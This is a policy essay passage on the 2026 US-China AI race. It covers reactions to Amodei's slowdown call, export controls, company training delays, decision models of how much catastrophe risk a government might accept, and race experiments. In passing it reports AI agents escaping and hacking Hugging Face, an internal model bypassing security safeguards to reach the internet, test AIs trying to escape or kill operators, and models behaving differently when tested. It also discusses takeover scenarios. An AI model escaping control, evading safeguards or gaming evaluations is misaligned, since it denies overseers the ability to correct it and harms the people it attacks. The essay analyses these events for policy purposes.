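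Others in Washington had different objections. The House Speaker, Mike Johnson, said that a moratorium would give up America's edge over China and that AI companies could regulate themselves. Sacks accused Amodei of seeking rules that would hold back newer rivals. He wrote that if the companies' unreleased models were frightening, they should slow down without asking anyone's permission, and that they faced huge legal liability if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack. Companies can slow down alone, as Sacks said, but one that does may fall behind, which is why Amodei wanted the others bound as well.

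The Chinese government was just as hostile. Its commerce ministry called the essay "further proof" that the United States wanted technological hegemony in AI, and its foreign ministry complained of fearmongering. In an editorial, the state-backed newspaper Global Times called the proposal a "Cold War playbook" for holding China back. Its editors did not dismiss the danger of losing control of AI outright, and added that shutting China out would increase it.

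Chinese commentators pointed to the tension in Amodei's plan. Xiang Ligang, who writes on technology policy, observed that Amodei accepted that China's cooperation would eventually be needed, yet asked Washington to cut off China's chip supply and openly hoped to widen the American lead. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) quotes Zhou Mi, a researcher at a Chinese trade academy, as saying that Americans always assume "other countries will do to them what they would do to others". Zhou's remark is a fair description of a security dilemma, but it applies to Beijing too.

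Like Baruch in 1946, Amodei wanted America to keep its advantage until its rival had accepted limits. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that China will never accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. It proposes that Washington threaten to throttle trade to get a deal that binds both sides. The threat might get China to negotiate, but it could also confirm the Global Times' interpretation.

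There was also distrust among the companies' own researchers. Liu Shengyu, who works at DeepSeek, wrote in a blog post on 13 September that if he slacked off, other companies' models would keep improving and end his career anyway. He therefore had "no choice but to join the cruel arms race", as translated in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026). He did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to share the best AI with everyone, and especially did not want Anthropic to control it. One engineer's post cannot show what Chinese researchers generally think, but it went viral, and his reasoning resembled that of OpenAI's founders, who started the company to keep AI out of Google's hands.

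Leicht and Singer (2026) note in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* that China opposed a slowdown partly because it feared American containment. Singer thinks China's position may change once Chinese companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. The leaders of the American companies called for a slowdown only after their own agents had misbehaved, which gives this view some support. Leicht adds that the companies had not yet agreed whether "pacing" would mean limiting capabilities, computing power or the share of resources that goes into new models. Until they do, nobody can check whether a company or a country is complying.

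### What governments actually did

In June 2026 the American government used export control law to make Anthropic, the country's leading AI company, withdraw its two most advanced models, because officials feared that users could get around the models' cybersecurity safeguards. The ban lasted twenty days, according to *'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026), and officials then limited the release of a new OpenAI model as well. Trump also signed an order that June that let companies choose whether to have new models reviewed before release, but a company that has seen the government force a competitor to withdraw its models may not feel free to refuse. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) describes the arrangement as licensing in practice.

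In September, less than two weeks after Trump had rejected the slowdown, Xi visited Washington and the two governments agreed to talk. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the two governments' statements, which are almost identical except that the Chinese one uses the term "AI". The agreement was partly a revival, because American and Chinese officials had held a similar dialogue in Geneva in May 2024.

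The incident channel is the more useful part. If an AI agent from one country attacked systems in the other, a quick explanation could keep officials from mistaking an accident for an act of war. Like the 1963 hotline, it required little of either side. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two sides also agreed to speed up work on crisis communications between their armed forces.

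Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, just after the United States had tightened its chip controls, and agreed that AI needed "minimum guardrails", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent told CNBC the next day that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. This went further than a 2024 understanding between Biden and Xi, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But Voice of America found no mention of it in the written statements after the talks, and Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how it would work. The agreement also concerns how armed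 forces use AI, and would not slow the development of more powerful models.

European governments had stronger legal powers and could be strict with less harm to their own industry, because no European company leads the race. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to examine general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their makers under the AI Act. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI over the agents that had escaped. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers thought the law's research exemption covered such tests. In November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which promises outside testing "where appropriate" but sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. Neither the United States nor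 China signed, and European governments can directly limit only what American and Chinese companies do in Europe.

Congress had passed no comprehensive law on AI by early December. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares the three major proposals its members had put forward for regulating the most advanced models. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

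| Proposal | Main difference from the others |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Requires approval before a company releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Puts government evaluators inside companies and allows limits on how fast capabilities grow |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to what Amodei asked for, but most of its measures would start only 18 months after it became law. Even if that happened in January 2027, they would start in mid-2028, well after the 6 to 12 months in which he feared a disaster. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January, which improves the chances of a strong bill. They would still need Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override his veto.

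### The companies slow down a little

Ma Jihua, a Chinese telecoms expert whom Qi interviewed in September, predicted that no company would slow down, because each wanted the others to slow down while it kept going. But that month OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models, at least for a few weeks, after one of its internal models got around security safeguards and reached the internet without permission, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026).

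On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next model from November to January. Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff from making models more capable to projects such as alignment. Anthropic will now wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using that model for research on making future models more capable.

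*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reprints a passage in which Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. Six weeks is between an eighth and a quarter of the 6 to 12 months by which he thought American companies led Chinese ones. The delay did not affect the models Anthropic was already selling, and outsiders cannot easily tell how much of it the company would have needed anyway. Moving the staff is stronger evidence, because Anthropic loses their work on their old projects for as long as they are away. Anthropic had told investors it would not slow frontier development on its own, yet it slightly slowed its work before its competitors had promised to do the same.

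Later the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published an essay proposing limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence, though these could change over time. Amodei set out what he wanted Congress to do. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) lists Amodei's five principles as risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier. Amodei still refused to pause, because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

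Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks this is too timid. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), he argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than any American lead, and so would require an agreement with China. He wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible, to gain time and to show Beijing that the offer is serious. It would resume, slowly, only if China were determined to race regardless. A pause would be a better signal than an essay because it requires a sacrifice. It would also give up part of the lead before anyone knew how Beijing would respond, a risk the Trump administration has refused to take.

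### Which outcomes the security dilemma predicted

If alarm mainly feeds the security dilemma, we would expect governments to respond by speeding up, refusing to hold back alone, and seeing the rival's defensive steps as hostile.

| Outcome | Words or measures? | Predicted? |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley summit and Biden's order, 2023 | Mostly words, with some duties to report | No |
| Turn to "winning the race", 2025 | Measures | In direction, but it began before the DeepSeek scare |
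| American withdrawal of Anthropic's models, June 2026 | Measure, lasting weeks | No |
| Trump's refusal to slow down, September 2026 | Words | Yes |
| Beijing's rejection of the slowdown call | Words | Yes |
| US–China incident channel and guardrail talks | Words, with a channel agreed | Not at odds with it |
| Tighter chip controls, November 2026 | Measure | Yes |
| Delays at OpenAI and Anthropic | Measures, lasting weeks | No |

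The prediction was most accurate about how the two governments interpreted each other. Amodei presented the chip controls as a way to gain time for safety, and Beijing took them as proof that safety was a pretext. American officials assumed that China would use any pause to get ahead. The incident channel is consistent with the prediction, because rivals in a security dilemma also want to avoid an accidental war.

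The idea of a race is least able to explain restraint at home. A government that thought only of beating China would hardly have taken its leading company's best models off the market for twenty days. Officials did so for security reasons, because they feared what other people might do with the models. The delays at OpenAI and Anthropic are also hard to explain as moves in a race, although fear of lawsuits and the wish to protect valuable secrets may have contributed. In each case, people were responding to a risk from a system they already had, and they could act without a rival's consent.

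Neither government is known to have responded to the alarm of 2026 with a crash programme to build superintelligence. This is also evidence against the prediction, but it is weak for two reasons. Washington could leave the racing to American companies, and by early December only twelve weeks had passed since Amodei's first essay. By comparison, the MAUD report came sixteen months after the Frisch–Peierls memorandum.

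## Does it matter which danger leaders believe in?

In September 2026, President Trump refused to slow AI down while calling the industry's warnings a hoax, so his refusal does not show what a leader who believed those warnings would do. Some campaigners are confident that such a leader would stop. They argue that a government that believes only in AI's power has a reason to race, but that no government would race if it believed AI would kill whoever built it first.

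### A race with no prize

The best-known version of this argument is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Its central claim is that if any group builds superintelligence with anything like today's methods, "everyone, everywhere on Earth will die" (quoted by Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas teaching site).

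In the interview *Will AI Kill Us All?* (Bateman and Soares, 2025), Soares explained how a superintelligence could kill people. Engineers create a modern AI by running a training process that adjusts a great many numbers, rather than by writing its behaviour line by line. They do not understand the result, so the AI may end up with aims nobody chose. Almost any aim is easier to achieve with more resources. A superintelligence that took the resources people need would kill them without hating them, much as builders destroy ants' nests.

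If that is right, an American superintelligence would be just as bad for Americans as a Chinese one. Unlike most warnings about AI, this argument removes both the hope of winning the race and the fear that a rival will win it.

Some campaigners prefer to talk about lost jobs or AI-assisted bioterrorists, because extinction sounds too strange. Soares, in *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, replies that measures against those dangers would not stop superintelligence, and that society will not end a suicidal race it doesn't know about. He recalls dinners at which people who worried about AI brought up terrorists, and a sitting elected official answered that he had a far more urgent fear. The official thought self-improving AI might lead to a superintelligence that wiped out humanity, perhaps within three years. Soares does not mention another reason to name extinction. A defence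 ministry that is warned AI could help terrorists design a virus also learns that AI could help design weapons, so it still has a reason to pursue the technology.

MIRI has turned the argument into a draft treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ computing operations and monitor those above 10²². DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴, so the ban would cover models like those of early 2025. Outside monitored sites, nobody could keep more computing power than that of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

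The treaty would also restrict research into better algorithms, because the computation needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling about threefold a year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take only 10²² in a little over four years, and developers could then build it without monitoring.

Scher and colleagues admit that the treaty would give up America's lead, and that in mid-2025 neither government was worried enough to sign it. They believe that leaders who understood the danger would act, and that even a 10% chance of human extinction should be enough to persuade them.

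But a leader who puts the chance of extinction from superintelligence at 10% still sees a 90% chance of something enormously valuable, and knows that a rival may see the same. That leader may be tempted to cheat on the treaty, whereas one who was certain that superintelligence would kill everyone would not cheat even without inspectors. The treaty provides for elaborate inspections, and Scher and colleagues expect each country to assume that the other is hiding chips.

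Scher and colleagues' list of alarmed people also includes some who are racing. Amodei has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10% to 25%, and Musk has indicated that he joined the race because it would happen without him. Scher and colleagues fairly call this a collective action problem, but it also means that believing in a 10% risk has not stopped people who expected their rivals to carry on.

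### How much risk is a victory worth?

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely. The statement did not call for America to stop alone. Roussel and colleagues describe how the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, replied that stopping alone would give China an enormous advantage, and pointed out that Alibaba's chief executive had just announced a plan to reach superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment.

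Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang had this attitude in mind when they recalled the slogan "Better dead than Red" and warned that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, they wrote that if several powers did this, it would amount to "global Russian roulette". If two powers each ran an independent 10% risk, the chance that at least one would lose control would be 19%.

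A small calculation shows how much risk a government might accept. Suppose it values a safe victory at 1, a rival's safe victory at *r* and a catastrophe at 0. Suppose also that it will win if it races, but that its AI will then cause a catastrophe with probability *q*. Racing is worth 1 − *q* on average, and holding back is worth *r* if the rival builds superintelligence safely. Racing therefore stops being worthwhile when *q* reaches 1 − *r*, which equals enmity in the Armstrong model.

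A government that considers a rival's victory half as good as its own (*r* = 0.5) will run a risk of up to 50%. Any government will accept a risk above 10% unless it considers a rival's victory at least nine tenths as good as its own. A government that believes "better dead than Red" has an *r* below 0 and would race at any risk.

The rival's AI may also be dangerous. If it would cause a catastrophe with probability *h*, holding back is worth only (1 − *h*)*r*, and the risk above which racing stops being worthwhile rises to 1 − (1 − *h*)*r*. The table gives this threshold.

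| Value of a rival's safe victory (*r*) | Rival's AI certain to be safe | Rival's AI carries a 20% risk | Rival's AI carries the same risk as one's own |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 92% | No limit below 100% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 60% | No limit below 100% |
| 0.9 | 10% | 28% | No limit below 100% |

The last column is awkward for campaigners because the government races however large the risk, as long as it is below 100%. If superintelligence is equally dangerous whoever builds it, and the rival will build it anyway, the danger reduces the value of racing and of holding back by the same proportion. This is another version of the "suicide region", in which the Lowy Institute thinks Washington and Beijing are already trapped. At 100%, racing and holding back are both worth nothing, so there is no reason to race. Yudkowsky and Soares are right that certainty like theirs would end the race, but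 a leader who was only very worried might carry on.

A leader who can get the rival to stop as well faces a different choice. If a government values a world without superintelligence at 0.8, it prefers mutual restraint to racing whenever *q* exceeds 20%, whatever it thinks of its rival. Roussel and colleagues likewise calculate separate thresholds for how bad losing control must look before a state pauses, one for pausing alongside its rival and one for pausing while its rival races. MIRI's figure of 10% is high enough for a leader to agree to stop if they value a world without superintelligence at 0.9 or more and trust the rival to keep the agreement.

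Governments can also try to raise *r*. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* recommends combining inspections with a way of sharing the benefits. In its model, inspections can calm the early stages of a race, but once they reveal that a rival is about to succeed, the side that is behind may rush out an unsafe system to avoid losing everything. A guaranteed share would make losing more bearable. In the calculation above, if the guarantee raised *r* from 0.5 to 0.9, the risk a government would take against a safe rival would fall from 50% to 10%. But a winner with a decisive strategic advantage could break its promise.

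### Dangerous in other hands

A leader can accept that AI is dangerous and still think their own side could manage it. Suppose a government puts the risk of disaster at 5% from its own AI and 40% from its rival's. It values its own safe victory at 1, a rival's safe victory at 0.5 and a disaster at 0. Racing is then worth 0.95, and holding back is worth 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. Before the government heard that the rival's AI was dangerous, it valued holding back at 0.5. The warning therefore strengthened its reason to race, much as fear of careless competitors led worried people to found OpenAI and Anthropic.

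Soares disputes this confidence. He told Bateman that researchers can test their methods on weak systems because nothing terrible happens when the methods fail. But at some point, he said, they will have to rely on those methods with an AI strong enough to escape and take control, and they won't be able to correct a failure then. A good record with earlier models is therefore limited reassurance. Bateman objected that people would be watching the AI, ready to switch it off. Soares agreed that they might recover from some early escapes but doubted that they would be so careful. He said people used to assure him that nobody would let a powerful AI onto the internet, but developers then connected their systems as soon as they could.

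*Most Technologies Aren't Races* makes a related argument, that anyone who believes a short lead in AI would be decisive should also believe in the danger of losing control of it. A short lead would be decisive only if AI improved enormously almost overnight, and then its makers would have no chance to fix one version before a far more powerful one replaced it. The post adds that everyone its author knows who expects such a leap is also pessimistic about AI. Aschenbrenner, who wanted to spend part of a lead on safety work, is a partial exception. Leaders who want to race need only agree with him that AI will improve fast enough for a lead to be decisive but slowly enough to control.

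Even careful governments may disagree about which systems are safe, and Rendall and colleagues point out that the least cautious one may decide the outcome for everyone. Suppose five developers examine the same dangerous design, and each has an independent 20% chance of mistaking it for a safe one. The chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%.

### Stopping a rival by force

A leader convinced that nobody could control superintelligence has no reason to build it but a very strong reason to stop everyone else. Under the MIRI treaty, members would begin with diplomacy and sanctions against a forbidden project and could escalate to other ways of disrupting it. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a TIME article written to introduce the sabotage proposal, describes a scenario with China on the verge of an AI that improves itself. It argues that American security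 would be in grave danger whether or not Beijing could control the AI, and that Washington might reasonably threaten cyberattacks on Chinese data centres.

Leaders who believe in the danger may therefore confront a rival instead of racing it. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash examine what might tempt states to go to war over AGI, either to secure its advantages or to deny them to a rival. The newsletter Import AI concluded from their work that the race makes war more likely if people believe in powerful AI. It said this traps people who advise governments, because explaining how much AI could change the world may make an attack more likely, while saying little leaves leaders unprepared. Rendall and colleagues see the same trade-off in that leaders who dismiss superintelligence as science fiction are less likely to attack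 a rival over it but more likely to underestimate the danger of losing control of it.

Leaders might take a more familiar danger more seriously. *Against racing to AGI* argues that AI could undermine nuclear deterrence by helping a country find its opponent's submarines, missiles and warheads, and that racing would leave less time to negotiate about it. A government can worry about that without believing in rogue superintelligence. But every navy would like an AI that can find enemy submarines, so this warning, like the one about bioterrorists, also gives leaders a reason to want the technology.

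### What a demonstration would show

Many researchers hope that evidence of AI misbehaving will persuade leaders when arguments have not, and there is already a good deal of such evidence. Soares described laboratory tests in which AIs apparently tried to escape, and others in which they were fooled into thinking they could kill their operators and tried to do so. He was unsure how much these tests showed, because the models might have been playing a role. He also noted that AI companies had seen these warning signs and had not stopped.

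Incidents outside such tests are harder to dismiss. Rendall and colleagues cite 2026 reports from OpenAI, the evaluation group METR and Britain's AI Security Institute as evidence that AI agents knowingly break rules. Two of the reports cover the agents that hacked the AI company Hugging Face. But that incident also showed that AI agents are capable of hacking a company. An official who reads about it may conclude that the technology needs restraint, that the country needs better hackers, or both.

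The calculation above shows how the second conclusion can cancel the first. Suppose a government puts the risk of catastrophe at 20% and values a rival's victory at 0.7. It will accept a risk of up to 30%, so it races. A demonstration then persuades it that the risk is 35%. If nothing else changed, it would stop. But if the demonstration also convinces it that AI is more powerful than it thought, and that a rival's victory would be worth only 0.5, it will accept a risk of up to 50% and keep racing, even though it is more frightened than before.

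A demonstration also has to persuade the rival, which may suspect that its competitor staged or exaggerated the evidence. When Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, Beijing treated it as a bid for American supremacy. A company that reports an attack by its own agents has some credibility, because the admission may bring lawsuits and regulation. It loses some of that credibility if it also calls for tighter chip controls on China in the same essay.

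A country needs much less trust in its rival when it can reproduce the evidence itself. An American laboratory could publish a test for deception, and Chinese researchers could run it on Chinese models. Rendall and colleagues favour sharing safety research partly because it would signal that a country wants to cooperate and avoid a race. But advanced models can often tell when someone is testing them and sometimes change their behaviour, so a model may pass and still be dangerous. A government that wanted to keep racing could then cite the result as justification.

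### Experiments and games

Few studies test any of this directly. In the most useful experiment, researchers would tell some people that a rival is about to win the AI race and others that nobody could control the resulting AI, then compare what the two groups wanted their government to do. Published experiments of this kind are hard to find.

The survey experiment *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) comes fairly close to testing this question. Participants choose between pairs of proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, in policing and in war. The proposals differ in whether they aim to strengthen safety or innovation, and in whether they rely on national or international rules. The choices can show whether people prefer safety to innovation, but not whether fear of a rival changes their minds, because the proposals do not mention one.

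*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which 338 participants raced in pairs. In each round, they chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them forward one and a half steps and earned them more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round after that had a 20% chance of being the last. Each unsafe choice raised the risk that a player who won or tied would suffer a setback. For a player who always chose the unsafe option, that risk reached 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

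The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but they found no significant difference. Participants' general willingness to take risks did not predict their choices either, but the other player's behavior did. In the fullest statistical model, when the two were level, a rival's unsafe choice in the previous round raised the odds of an unsafe choice by roughly 80%. Players who were behind also took more risks than players who were ahead.

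These results suggest that seeing a careful rival does more to make people careful than seeing a frightening number. They are tentative, because the researchers looked for the effect of the rival's behaviour only after their main predictions had failed. The experiment also left out the feature of AI that matters most here, which is that losing control of a superintelligence would endanger both sides. A reckless player in the experiment endangered only themselves. It is therefore better evidence about the fear of falling behind than about the fear of a shared catastrophe.

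Strategy games put people in a more realistic setting. In Intelligence Rising, players act as governments and technology companies as AI advances. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on the experience of facilitators who ran 43 games over four years. According to Axios' summary in *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), the facilitators usually saw a race develop between the companies, which stressed safety when talking to governments but often gave it a low priority internally. Governments that thought they were falling behind sometimes used military force to stop the leader from deploying its AI.

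One session in Paris brought together 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. According to TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks*, the American team had blocked all chip exports to China within an hour, and the moderator announced that this had made an invasion of Taiwan more likely. Many of the players knew a good deal about the dangers of AI, but the game still escalated. However, the moderator decided how dangerous the export ban was, and the real Chinese government might have reacted differently. The 43 games also had no comparison group whose players began with different beliefs, and people who play a game about an AI race may expect to race.

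RAND's exercises come closest to linking what people believe with what they recommend. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on a series in which participants advised the American government on a scenario called Two Moonshots. Those who thought AGI would give a lasting advantage to whoever had it first wanted a more aggressive response that would bypass the government's usual procedures. Their advice also depended on how much time they thought was left.

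This fits the claim that belief in AI's power makes people hurry. But the participants already held these beliefs, and those who expected a first-mover advantage may also have been more hawkish. RAND could separate the effect of the beliefs from that of hawkishness by running the same scenario with randomly assigned briefings, one stressing the advantage of being first, one the danger of losing control, and one both.
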